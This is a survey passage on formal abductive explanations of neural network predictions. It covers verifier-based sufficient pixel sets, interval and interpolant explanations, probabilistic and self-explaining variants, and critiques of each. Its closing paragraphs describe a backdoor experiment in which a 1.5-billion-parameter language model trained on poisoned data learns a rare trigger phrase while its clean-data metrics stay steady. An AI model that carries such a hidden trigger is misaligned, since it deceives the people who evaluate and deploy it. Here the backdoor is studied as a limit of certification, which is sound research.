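FaVeX was 3 to 16 times as fast as binary search and found explanations of the same size, since all three methods processed the features in the same order. The narrower counterexample search contributed most to the speed-up. On the larger GTSRB network, reusing cases cut the time from 477 to 275 seconds, the narrower search cut it to 55, and the switch to single features cut it to 30. This is strong evidence for the speed-up, but only on networks with at most 100 ReLUs.

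### A network with 230,000 ReLUs

The harder test used two convolutional networks trained to be easier to verify. CNN-3 has about 25,000 ReLUs, and CNN-7 has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. These counts are for colour images, and the MNIST versions are somewhat smaller. Each query had a 60-second limit. The table compares explanations under the standard definition with those under the new one, all computed with FaVeX.

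| Network, data and ε | Definition | Pixels in explanation | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | standard | 247.8 | 0 | 247.8 | 2,690 s |
| | new | 254.7 | 160.3 | 94.4 | 613 s |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 461.0 | 0 | 461.0 | 8,984 s |
| | new | 462.1 | 210.4 | 251.7 | 1,151 s |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | standard | 452.0 | 0 | 452.0 | 14,318 s |
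| | new | 456.7 | 207.3 | 249.3 | 4,447 s |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | standard | 730.7 | 0 | 730.7 | 25,487 s |
| | new | 733.3 | 467.0 | 266.3 | 6,533 s |

With the standard definition, the verifier spent about four hours on each MNIST image for CNN-7 and found no counterexamples, so none of the 452 pixels is known to be necessary. With the new definition, it found 207 counterexamples in about 74 minutes.

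The CNN-7 figures are averages over only the first three test images of each data set, and the CNN-3 figures cover ten. The gap is large enough that the speed-up is unlikely to be an accident of such a small sample, but the exact counts could change a lot with other images.

The standard method's times are also lower than the time limit suggests. If all 452 undecided pixels had used their full 60 seconds, CNN-7 would have needed more than 27,000 seconds per MNIST image, so the verifier apparently stopped many queries early. It might have decided some of them if it had run longer.

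The new explanations were up to 3% larger, as expected from the nine-feature example, because letting undecided features vary makes it harder to free later ones. The paper also reports that one MNIST image had four more free pixels under the new definition. That goes against the averages, and "more" is probably a slip for "fewer".

Most of the gain on CNN-7 came from the new definition rather than the search method. De Palma and colleagues used the new definition with each search method. On MNIST, FaVeX took 4,447 seconds per image and found 207 counterexamples, while testing pixels one by one took 7,980 seconds and found 142. On CIFAR-10, the times were 6,533 and 6,869 seconds, and the counts were almost equal. Binary search was slower than one-by-one testing on both datasets because so many pixels had to stay fixed, and reusing cases barely helped.

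These explanations are still hard to read because they cover 58% of an MNIST image and more than 70% of a CIFAR-10 image. De Palma and colleagues show one digit whose counterexample pixels form a small area and suggest a recognisable change into another digit. The counterexample pixels could therefore be a useful summary, but they are guaranteed to be sufficient only together with the undecided pixels.

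### Does ordering by margin help?

De Palma and colleagues ran FaVeX with the VeriX+ order and with two versions of the margin order. One bounds the margin with intervals, and the other with α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of its linear bounds. The table gives the average number of pixels per explanation.

| Network and data | VeriX+ order | Margin, intervals | Margin, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
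| 20 ReLUs, MNIST | 72.1 | 70.9 | 79.9 |
| 100 ReLUs, MNIST | 77.5 | 82.7 | 102.4 |
| CNN-3, MNIST | 247.4 | 254.7 | 289.9 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 429.3 | 456.7 | 552.3 |
| 20 ReLUs, GTSRB | 357.3 | 355.5 | 352.3 |
| 100 ReLUs, GTSRB | 289.6 | 287.3 | 287.0 |
| 100 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 222.7 | 221.0 | 204.2 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 468.9 | 466.4 | 462.1 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 735.7 | 729.3 | 733.3 |

The argument for the margin is sound because the verifier has to keep the margin positive, but the order made little difference on colour images, where the largest saving was about 8%, and the VeriX+ order did better on three of the four MNIST networks. Tighter bounds did not reliably give better orders either. On every MNIST network, α-CROWN led to larger explanations than plain intervals. A more exact score for each feature still does not account for how features act together.

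### The largest models so far

CNN-7 appears to be the largest network for which a proved sufficient set of pixels has been computed. It has far more ReLUs than ResNet-2B, the largest network in *FAME*, and far more than the few tens that Huang and Marques-Silva gave as the limit in 2023. But its training made it unusually easy to verify, and the same methods can fail on much smaller networks without that advantage. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* reports that, with ε set to 100%, VeriX failed on most image classification cases once the hidden layers had 200 neurons each. It did well on medical data, which has far fewer features.

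Formal abductive explanations are not yet feasible for the largest current models because, as Bassan and colleagues write, verification queries "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". The closest results for transformers, the design behind today's language models, are the VeriX+ explanations of small classifiers for film reviews and taxiway pictures. Three papers from 2026 study larger or more familiar models, but each proves something other than an abductive explanation of a language model's output.

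In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain image classifiers such as ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text. They use named concepts, such as "harbour" for a picture of a ship, as features. They look for a minimal set of concepts that preserves the predicted class when they erase any of the others from the model's internal representation.

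Checking every combination of erasures would take exponentially many runs. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, if erasing all the concepts outside the explanation leaves the class unchanged, erasing only some of them does too. The method scales because it needs only one run of the model's last part, but it uses no verifier and its guarantee does not cover a region of inputs. The guarantee also depends on the assumption, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

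*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It studies a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one task, in this case closing a quotation with the right mark. The researchers removed the network's normalisation steps, replaced some of its attention heads with short programs, and then verified the circuit over 1,280 prompts. The result covers only the modified model on those prompts, which are few enough that they could also be checked by running every one.

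*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers a continuous region for BERT-tiny, a very small language model. It tests whether findings about the model's inner workings on one input also hold nearby, with ε between 0.001 and 0.002 in the space of word embeddings. The closest two of the model's 30,522 vocabulary items are 0.030 apart, and the typical distance from an item to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, so no word can turn into another within such a region. An abductive explanation at this radius could prove that a few words are sufficient for the prediction while the embeddings of the other words shift slightly, but it would not cover any sentence in which one of those other words had been replaced.

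## Explanations that allow ranges of values

Even when a verifier answers every query, an abductive explanation covers few other inputs because it holds each fixed feature at one exact value. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* gives the example of a diagnosis based on a blood pressure of 140.0. The guarantee may not extend to a reading of 140.1, even though the difference could be measurement error. In the small network, the explanation {1} covers only inputs with x1 = 1, and an input drawn at random from the domain has probability zero of meeting that condition.

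The same guarantee holds for half of all inputs. Logit A is x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1), which is never below x1, and logit B is 0.5, so the network predicts A whenever x1 > 0.5, whatever x2 and x3 are. The threshold cannot be lower, because the two logits tie at (0.5, 0, 0).

### Widening fixed values into ranges

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an abductive explanation S and give each feature i in S a set of values Eᵢ that contains the observed value, such that

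for every x in D: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = c.

Each Eᵢ must also be as large as possible with the others held fixed. The result is an inflated explanation, or an interval explanation when every Eᵢ is a range of numbers. The guarantee covers the whole domain, so the features outside S can take any value.

One of their examples is a grading rule. The final score is either the project mark or a weighted average (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework), whichever is higher, and a score from 7 to just under 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. One explanation is the quiz and project marks, which guarantee a B whatever the other marks are. The method raises the quiz mark in steps of 0.2 and checks each time that a B is still guaranteed. It stops at 6.6, because at 6.8 a student with full marks for the exam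 and homework would score 9.04 and get an A. The final explanation guarantees a B for any quiz mark up to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8.

The exact limits are about 6.67 and 9, so the range found in steps stops slightly short of each limit. Smaller steps get closer but need more checks. Izza and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using only random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. Trees compare each feature with a finite list of thresholds, so a program can test whole intervals between thresholds. Producing an explanation took an average of 7.11 seconds across 38 data sets.

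A neural network has no such list. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, replace the steps with an optimisation problem. To find the lower end of a feature's range, a solver finds the highest value below the observed one at which some input allowed by the rest of the rule gets another class. Between that value and the observed one, the class cannot change under the rest of the rule, so the range starts just above that value. The solver finds the upper end in the same way. For {1} in the small network, it maximises x1 subject to x1 + ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1) ≤ 0.5, and finds 0.5. They call this method Onestep because it solves one problem for each end of each range.

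### Why the order of widening matters

The small network's other explanation, {2, 3}, has to guarantee class A even when x1 = 0, which requires x2 + x3 > 1.5. If Onestep widens feature 2 first, while x3 is still 1, it gets x2 > 0.5. x3 must then stay at 1, because x2 may be barely above 0.5. A random input still has probability zero of satisfying the resulting rule, "x2 > 0.5 and x3 = 1".

A second method, Twostep, leaves room for later features by first taking only a fraction p of each range, then widening all of them again. With p = 0.5, it runs as follows:

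1. Feature 2 could go down to 0.5, so the program lets it go halfway, to 0.75.
2. Feature 3 could now go down to 0.75, so the program lets it go to 0.875.
3. The program widens feature 2 again, and it reaches 0.625.
4. Feature 3 cannot go any lower, so it stays at 0.875.

The rule is now "x2 > 0.625 and x3 ≥ 0.875", which covers 4.7% of all inputs. The best possible pair of ranges, with both features above 0.75, would cover 6.25%.

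The same thing happens with real data. For one iris flower that a classifier labels *setosa*, Onestep first widened the sepal width to a range of 2.51 to 4.40 cm. The petal length (1.40 cm) and petal width (0.30 cm) then could not increase. Twostep stopped the sepal width at 2.84 cm, which let the petal length rise to 1.73 cm and the petal width to 0.38 cm. Twostep's rule covered 13 of the 150 flowers in the data set, while Onestep's covered 8.

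Rocha Filho and colleagues tested both methods on linear support vector machines, which classify by the sign of a single weighted sum, and on ReLU networks with one hidden layer and as many neurons as features, so at most 34. The table shows the average number of data points each rule covered for the neural networks, with p = 0.25, and the average time per explanation.

| Data set (features, data points) | Onestep | Twostep |
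|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion (4, 748) | 149.6 points, 0.14 s | 157.8 points, 0.16 s |
| Banknote (4, 1,372) | 25.2 points, 0.16 s | 33.3 points, 0.20 s |
| Pima diabetes (8, 768) | 7.4 points, 0.26 s | 8.9 points, 0.38 s |
| Glass (9, 214) | 1.5 points, 0.34 s | 2.5 points, 0.52 s |
| Wine (13, 178) | 1.0 points, 0.45 s | 1.0 points, 0.71 s |
| Ionosphere (34, 351) | 1.0 points, 1.94 s | 1.0 points, 4.02 s |

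The paper's headline gain of 72.6% comes from the Glass data, where it amounts to one extra data point. On every data set with 13 or more features, the typical rule covered only the input it was meant to explain. Ranges therefore help most when there are few features. The experiments did not include timings for the older step-by-step method, so the claim that Onestep is faster rests on the argument about step sizes.

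### Allowing small changes in the fixed features

*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* reverses the procedure by having the user choose a tolerance δ in advance. The program then looks for a minimal set S of features that guarantees the class when each feature in S moves by up to δ and every other feature takes any value in its domain. A distance-restricted explanation instead fixes the features in S and limits changes in the others to a distance of ε.

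The program first uses the verifier Marabou to check whether the class is guaranteed not to change when all features stay within δ of their original values. If it isn't, no such explanation exists. Otherwise the program runs the deletion algorithm. In the small network, {1} works for δ below 0.5, because x1 then stays above 0.5. The set {2, 3} works only for δ below 0.25, because 2(1 − δ) has to exceed 1.5. At δ = 0.3, {1} is the only explanation, and for δ of 0.5 or more there is none.

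The features in such an explanation are always sufficient, but they may not be minimal once the tolerance is removed, so they do not always form an ordinary abductive explanation, contrary to the paper's claim. Suppose logit B in the small network were 0.9 and δ were 0.2. Fixing x1 to within 0.2 would allow logit A to fall to 0.8, and no pair of features would be enough, so the explanation would be {1, 2, 3}. With exact values, {1} alone is sufficient.

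The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons on five tabular data sets. Computing an explanation took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds, compared with 4.6 to 34.9 seconds when widening ranges in steps of 0.01. The paper did not compare its method with the faster optimisation approach. At larger tolerances, inputs often had no explanation. On the Leaf data, fewer than half had one at δ = 0.03 and above.

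The paper also reports that these explanations cover up to 20–50% of the "area" of the widened ones. This "area" is probably based on the total width of the ranges. It can't be a volume, because in the paper's Glass example the widened rule allows potassium only one value and so has zero volume, yet the paper gives the coverage as 43%. The widened rule in that example also doesn't contain the tolerant rule, which allows potassium to vary.

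### One explanation for a group of inputs

The same algorithm can produce an explanation for several similar inputs with the same class. It averages the inputs and checks that the average gets that class too. It then sets each feature's tolerance to δ times the feature's standard deviation within the group, and explains the average. The network is proved to give the same class to every input whose values for the explanation's features lie within these tolerances of the average.

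The experiments used values of δ of at most 0.18, so the guarantee can't cover the whole group unless its members agree on every feature in the explanation. The standard deviation is a kind of average distance from the mean, so if members differ on a feature, at least one must be much further than 0.18 standard deviations from the mean. The paper acknowledges that its group explanations were not formally valid for each member.

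It evaluates them instead by how well they identify the features that matter to the members. The reference score for a feature is the share of a member's abductive explanations that contain it, with shorter explanations counting for more. On the five real data sets, the rank correlation between the group's scores and the members' was between 0.68 and 0.91, compared with 0.36 to 0.59 for SHAP and 0.16 to 0.59 for LIME. The comparison favours the new method, because neither SHAP nor LIME is designed to measure this quantity. The scores were about as good with δ = 0 as with larger values, so the benefit comes from explaining the average input, and the tolerance adds little. Computing a group's scores this way was about ten times faster than listing every member's explanations.

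### Explanations as logical formulas

Ranges limit each feature separately, so they cannot fully express the condition x2 + x3 > 1.5 in the small network, which allows a lower x2 if x3 is higher. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) let an explanation be any logical formula about the features that guarantees the class wherever the formula is true. Their tool, SpEXplAIn, obtains such formulas by Craig interpolation.

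Suppose two formulas P and Q contradict each other. A Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from P, contradicts Q, and mentions only variables that appear in both. For example, let P be "x = 4 and y = x + 1" and Q be "y = z and z < 3". Then "y ≥ 3" is an interpolant. It follows from P because P implies that y is 5, and it contradicts Q because Q implies that y is less than 3. It mentions only y, the one variable that P and Q share.

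When interpolation is used to explain a prediction, P fixes the features to their observed values, and Q encodes the network, the domain and a change of class. P and Q share only the feature variables, so the interpolant contains no other variables. It is an explanation because it is true of the observed input and rules out a change of class.

The solver derives the interpolant from its proof that P and Q contradict each other. For the small network, a proof can split on the second hidden neuron. If the neuron is off, logit A is x1, so a change of class requires x1 ≤ 0.5. If it is on, logit A is x1 + x2 + x3 − 1, so a change requires x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1.5. The observed input has x1 = 1 and x1 + x2 + x3 = 3, so it meets neither condition. The interpolant's limit on x1 can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and its limit on the sum can be anywhere between 1.5 and 3. Algorithms that produce "strong"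 interpolants set these limits close to the observed input, and algorithms that produce "weak" interpolants set them closer to the class boundary.

The weakest limits give "x1 > 0.5 and x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5". Either half is enough on its own, because the ReLU term is always at least 0 and at least x2 + x3 − 1. SpEXplAIn has a separate step that removes such unnecessary conditions, which shortens the formula and enlarges its region. The table gives the share of all inputs that each condition covers.

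| Condition | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 | 0% |
| x2 > 0.625 and x3 ≥ 0.875 | 4.7% |
| x2 + x3 > 1.5 | 12.5% |
| x1 > 0.5 and x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5 | 35.4% |
| x1 > 0.5 | 50% |
| x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5 | 50% |
| x1 > 0.5 or x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5 | 64.6% |

The last condition covers every input that the network assigns to class A.

Labbaf and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons:

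| Explanation | Features not held at one value | Conditions in the formula | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The first column overstates the difference, since it counts a feature even if its value can vary only slightly. Neither the interval regions nor the interpolants' regions contained the other. Interpolation gave a strictly larger region only when it started from the interval explanation.

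The formulas are also harder to read. Reducing the 51 conditions to a minimal set left 6.4 on average, but raised the time to 7.95 seconds. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, an interpolant had 209 conditions, each of which can involve all 784 pixels. The weakest algorithm produced more than 67,000 conditions, and attempts to minimise the formulas timed out.

The tool can also hold all but two features at their observed values and find a relation between those two. In one such plot, high heart attack risk goes with older age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues present this relation as realistic, although doctors normally associate risk with high blood pressure.

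### Fixing the neurons' states

Interpolation needs only one query, but the solver has to consider every neuron's on and off states, and this becomes too slow in deep networks. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (September 2026) reduces the work by holding neurons in the state that they have at the observed input:

1. Replace each chosen ReLU with the linear piece for that state.
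2. Compute an interpolant for this simpler network.
3. Add the conditions under which the chosen neurons stay in those states.

Wherever the added conditions hold, the simpler network and the original compute the same logits. The interpolant guarantees the class for the simpler network, so the combined formula guarantees it for the original.

In the small network, both hidden neurons are on at (1, 1, 1). Fixing them on gives a simpler network with logit A = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1, which gives the interpolant x1 + x2 + x3 > 1.5. The formula also includes the conditions x1 > 0 and x2 + x3 > 1, which keep both neurons on. It excludes (1, 0, 0), which the original network also assigns to A, so fixing neurons can lose part of the region.

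In the experiments, fixing neurons often enlarged the region instead. For heart attack networks with one to four hidden layers, fixing every neuron always gave a region that contained the one from the full network, when the solver used hints about which states to try first. The simpler constraints probably help the interpolation generalise. But this test used a strong interpolation algorithm, which stays close to the observed input, and comparisons with weaker algorithms were often inconclusive.

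The gain in network depth is clearer. With 50 neurons per layer, the earlier version of SpEXplAIn never finished beyond four hidden layers. The new methods explained image classifiers with up to 14 hidden layers, within 10 or 15 minutes per image. Fixing every neuron still led to timeouts on some deep digit and CIFAR-10 networks. A more reliable hybrid method finds an adversarial example and fixes only the neurons whose state is the same for that example and the observed input.

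These explanations can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes each, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that people have trouble reading such formulas and use geometric methods to interpret them. One method finds the darkest image that a formula covers, which takes a few seconds for a handwritten digit. For three digits, these images were much darker than those VeriX explanations allowed, even though VeriX let the free pixels take any value. Each image is only one point in the region its formula covers, so a pixel that is black in it may have to stay bright when other pixels change.

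## Whether a proved sufficient set explains the prediction

An ordinary abductive explanation of an image often contains hundreds of pixels, so people struggle to read it, as they do long logical formulas. Its size is one of several reasons to doubt that a proved sufficient set explains a prediction. Critics can also object that one decision has many such sets, that the proof lets features outside the set take values that never occur together, that the set may be empty, and that a proof about the prediction reveals little about how the network reached it.

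### Too many features to read

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Narayanan and others in which 100 participants responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were larger. Better search can shorten explanations only so far, because the smallest one can itself be large. On the MNIST network of Bassan and Katz, explanations were on average at most 61% larger than the smallest ones, so a perfect search would have shortened them by at most 38% on average. Canizales and colleagues replace pixels with named concepts, which makes it easier to judge whether a model relies on something irrelevant, but their guarantee doesn't cover a region of inputs.

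Probabilistic explanations keep the original features and weaken the guarantee. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, accept a set S of fixed features when

(number of inputs that agree with v on S and get class c) / (number of inputs that agree with v on S) ≥ T,

where the user chooses the threshold T. For continuous features, volumes take the place of the counts.

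With T = 0.85, the minimal sets in the small network are {1}, {2} and {3}. {2} qualifies for the same reason it qualified as an anchor. It is as short as {1}, but the prediction changes for one in eight of the inputs that have the same value of feature 2.

The weaker definition also complicates the search, because fixing another feature can lower a probability, though it never breaks a guarantee. Suppose a classifier has two features with ten possible values each, and predicts A when both have their observed values or neither does. With both features free, 82 of the 100 inputs get class A. With one fixed at its observed value, only one in ten does, and with both fixed, the class is certain. For T = 0.8, the deletion algorithm starts with both features fixed, can't free either one alone, and returns both, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

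Izza and colleagues call such a set locally minimal. They cite earlier tests on decision trees in which 99.8% of the locally minimal sets were truly minimal, so the problem may be rare in practice.

Their program starts from an abductive explanation and drops features as long as the estimated probability stays above T. It estimates the probability with an approximate counting tool or by running the classifier on random inputs. A standard bound shows that 738 random inputs are enough to get within 0.05 of the true probability with 95% confidence. The program makes one estimate per feature, so with 784 features it needs 2,071 inputs per estimate to have 95% confidence that all the estimates are within 0.05.

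They tested this on binarized networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images, with T = 0.99 and the counting tool. Across seven pairs of digits, the average explanation shrank from 26.8 pixels to 11.1. The average time rose from half a second to 146 seconds, and for 0 against 8 the program timed out on 11 of 100 images.

Eleven pixels are much easier to look at than 27, but the 99% probability is less reassuring than it sounds because it treats every combination of free pixels as equally likely, and almost all of those combinations are noise. So the network gives the same label to nearly all noise images that contain these pixels, but every realistic image of the other digit that contains them could be among the remaining 1%. Drawing the free pixels from realistic images would make the probability more meaningful, but that requires a model of realistic images.

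### Many explanations for one decision

The deletion algorithm returns one explanation, which depends on the order in which it tests the features. The duality with contrastive explanations allows a program to list all of them, but a list of 184,756 is too long to read. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) scores each feature by the share of all abductive explanations that contain it.

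In their example, a set of boosted trees predicts that a person earns less than $50,000 a year. The prediction has two abductive explanations, one consisting of education and weekly hours and the other of education and marital status. Education therefore scores 1, and hours and marital status score 0.5 each. LIME and SHAP both gave a nonzero score to a feature called "relationship", which appears in neither explanation, and neither ranked education highest.

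One criticism, which Yu and colleagues raise themselves, is that a feature in a short explanation should count for more than one in a long explanation. In their weighted version, each explanation has one vote and divides it equally among its features. The choice matters in the small network, whose abductive explanations over the whole domain are {1} and {2, 3} and whose contrastive ones are {1, 2} and {1, 3}:

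| Feature | Share of abductive explanations | Weighted share | Share of contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls the unweighted score an unbiased measure of a feature's influence. That is hard to accept when the score ranks the three features equally and two similar ways of counting rank feature 1 first. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) points out that the two abductive scores match the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices, which political scientists use to measure the power of voters in a coalition. Each index follows from its own assumptions about what power is, so a user who chooses a score also accepts its assumptions.

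A user who keeps only the top-scoring features also loses the guarantee, because those features may not be sufficient. Education, for example, is in every explanation of the income prediction, but it does not guarantee the prediction without one of the other two features.

Exact scores are hard to compute, because even deciding whether a feature scores above zero is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for some classifiers. Yu and colleagues approximate them by stopping the listing algorithm early. They found that a search for abductive explanations first has to collect many contrastive ones, so they search for contrastive explanations instead and keep the abductive ones found along the way. The explanations found first are not guaranteed to be typical of the rest.

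Their experiments used boosted trees. On the binarized digit networks, Izza and colleagues also collected the pixels that appear in at least one known explanation. There were about 43 such pixels for telling 0 from 8, compared with 29 in a single explanation, so a user who sees only one explanation misses about a third of the 43. A single explanation for CNN-7 took more than an hour, so a useful sample of explanations would take days.

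### Inputs that could never occur

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) acknowledges that most formal work assumes every input is possible, which is often false. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, restrict the guarantee to possible inputs. In the notation used here, a set S is sufficient when

for every x in D that satisfies the constraints: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = c.

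Their example is a company that shortlists graduates according to which of four courses they took: logic, knowledge representation, probability and artificial intelligence. The classifier shortlists a student who took only probability and artificial intelligence. Without the school's rules as constraints, the explanation is that the student took both courses and did not take logic. But the school requires probability as a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, so the explanation can leave probability out. For a student who took all four, knowledge representation alone is enough to explain the decision under the school's rules, but without them the explanation also needs logic or probability.

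Constraints never make explanations longer. If a set guarantees the class for all inputs, it also guarantees it for the possible ones, so every unconstrained explanation contains a constrained one. However, Gorji and Rubin show that labelling all impossible inputs as another class, which may seem natural, produces the longest explanations, because the guarantee then has to rule those inputs out.

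The main difficulty is that the constraints are usually unknown. Yu and colleagues extracted rules such as "a husband is married" from the training data, and their program listed the rules each explanation relied on, so that a person who doubted a rule could reject the explanation. This works for tables, but no one has a list of rules that separates realistic photographs from unrealistic ones. A small radius ε still allows unrealistic inputs, although it keeps them close to a real one.

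### Training a network to supply its own sufficient subset

Another reply is to make the strange inputs familiar to the network. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a network with two outputs, a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network processes each input twice:

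1. It predicts a class and selects a subset of features.
2. The training program keeps the subset at its observed values, changes the other features and runs the network again.
3. The program adjusts the weights to make the first prediction correct, the second prediction match the first, and the subset small.

The program can set the other features to a fixed value such as black, draw them at random, or use an adversarial attack to look for the values within ε that are most likely to change the class. The attack corresponds most closely to an abductive explanation. The table compares subsets from networks trained with the attack at ε = 0.12 to Anchors' explanations of ordinary networks.

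| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the input fixed, Anchors | 8.98% | 20.88% | 20.29% |
| Share of the input fixed, trained subsets | 1.42% | 12.99% | 0.46% |
| Subsets that withstood the attack, Anchors | 97.5% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| Subsets that withstood the attack, trained subsets | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Change in accuracy from the training | +0.15% | −1.96% | −4.7% |

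The trained networks output their subsets almost instantly, while Anchors took about two minutes per ImageNet photograph. The ImageNet network is a ResNet50, far beyond what the verifiers that produce abductive explanations can handle.

But nobody has proved that any of these subsets is sufficient. The percentages measure how often an attack failed to find a counterexample, which is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists. For ImageNet, the attack found a counterexample for 19% of the subsets, so those are not sufficient.

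The other percentages may be too high. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, a verifier confirmed only 25% of Anchors explanations on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10, while 97.5% and 86.5% passed the attack here at a much larger radius. The gap could come from the different networks or from any queries the verifier left undecided, but an attack that misses many counterexamples would also produce it.

A verifier could check whether a subset is sufficient with one query, whereas a search needs hundreds. This check would take little compute for the MNIST network, which is an ordinary feed-forward network. If it succeeded, the user would have a proved sufficient set of about eleven pixels, though perhaps not a minimal one.

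The method also requires retraining, so a bank that already uses a network would get explanations of the retrained network rather than the original.

The trade-offs are different for text. On film reviews, networks were trained to select a subset of the words and keep their prediction when a special mask word replaced the rest. They selected 29% of the review, and the prediction held in 98% of cases. With random replacement words, the subsets grew to 50%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with either kind of replacement.

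### When no feature has to be fixed

Where a network is robust to small changes in an input, the abductive explanation is the empty set, as it was for almost half the inputs in the aircraft experiment at the smaller radius. Explanations contain fewer features as the network becomes more robust.

One reading is that these explanations show how sensitive the label is to small changes, not why the network chose it. A network that labels an image as a 7 must depend on some of its pixels, because it does not label every image as a 7. If no change within ε alters the label, the explanation can be empty, which leaves out all of those pixels. On this view, a non-empty explanation has a milder form of the same defect, because it lists the pixels where small changes could alter the label, and these may not be the ones that led the network to label the image as a 7.

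The opposing reading is that an empty set means approximate values of all the features are enough, not that no feature matters, because free features still have to stay within ε of their observed values. Increasing ε can show which approximate values matter. The small network has the empty explanation at ε = 0.4, but at ε = 0.8 its explanations are {1} and {2, 3}.

The second reading correctly describes what the proof establishes, and it answers the objection for small networks and tabular data. It helps less for images, because a larger ε brings back unrealistic inputs and makes verification harder. The radius at which the explanation becomes informative may therefore be too large to verify.

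Reported averages need care for the same reason. Wu and colleagues' averages, which leave out empty explanations, show that adversarial training made explanations 28% smaller. Counting empty explanations as zero pixels would make the reduction 64%, because the share of empty explanations rose from 4% to 52%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the trained network has learned which pixels carry the key information. The results are consistent with that, but they would be the same if the network had only become less sensitive to small changes everywhere.

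### Whether a certified prediction certifies the reasons

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, present a theorem that seems to undermine any explanation based on proofs about predictions. According to the theorem, two models can get identical results on every test that uses only the inputs, correct labels and model outputs in a sample of data, yet differ greatly in their explanations and in their accuracy after deployment. Such tests include accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage, which measures how often the set of labels a model offers contains the right one.

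The proof constructs the two models using a feature that is always zero in the test data. One model ignores this feature, and the other gives it a large weight. Their outputs agree on all the test data, so no test of this kind can distinguish them. When the feature becomes active after deployment, the second model starts to make mistakes. In a numerical check, its accuracy fell to 0.41, compared with 0.82 for the first.

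The "explanation" in the theorem is a profile of how strongly the model's score responds to each feature, calculated from gradients. An abductive explanation is a different object, and it can reveal the difference between the two models. Suppose the small network has a fourth feature, x4, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 in all the data. The original network ignores it, and an altered version subtracts 2·x4 from logit A. The abductive explanations for the input (1, 1, 1, 0) are:

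| Inputs covered by the guarantee | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at most ε, for ε below 0.3 | empty set | empty set |
| The whole domain | {1} and {2, 3} | {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} |
| Only inputs with x4 = 0 | {1} and {2, 3} | {1} and {2, 3} |

Over the whole domain, every explanation of the altered network contains feature 4, because raising x4 to 1 always flips the class. A proof over the whole domain covers inputs that never appear in the data, so it isn't the kind of test that the theorem is about. Shakhovska and colleagues include certified robustness among the guarantees that their theorem covers, but this is wrong whenever the certified region contains inputs outside the data. They also conclude that detecting the altered model requires access to its internal structure. This is true within the theorem, where tests use only inputs with x4 = 0, but someone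 who ran the model on an input with x4 = 1 would notice the change without looking at the weights.

The table also shows that the objection does apply to abductive explanations if the region is too small or a constraint fixes x4 at 0, because the two networks then have the same explanations. Excluding unnatural inputs can therefore hide a feature that was never active in the data but becomes active later. This is a realistic concern because someone could plant such a feature on purpose. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on data that contained a rare trigger phrase. Its conformal coverage on clean data stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, while the share of inputs on which the phrase produced the attacker's label rose from 39% to 99%.

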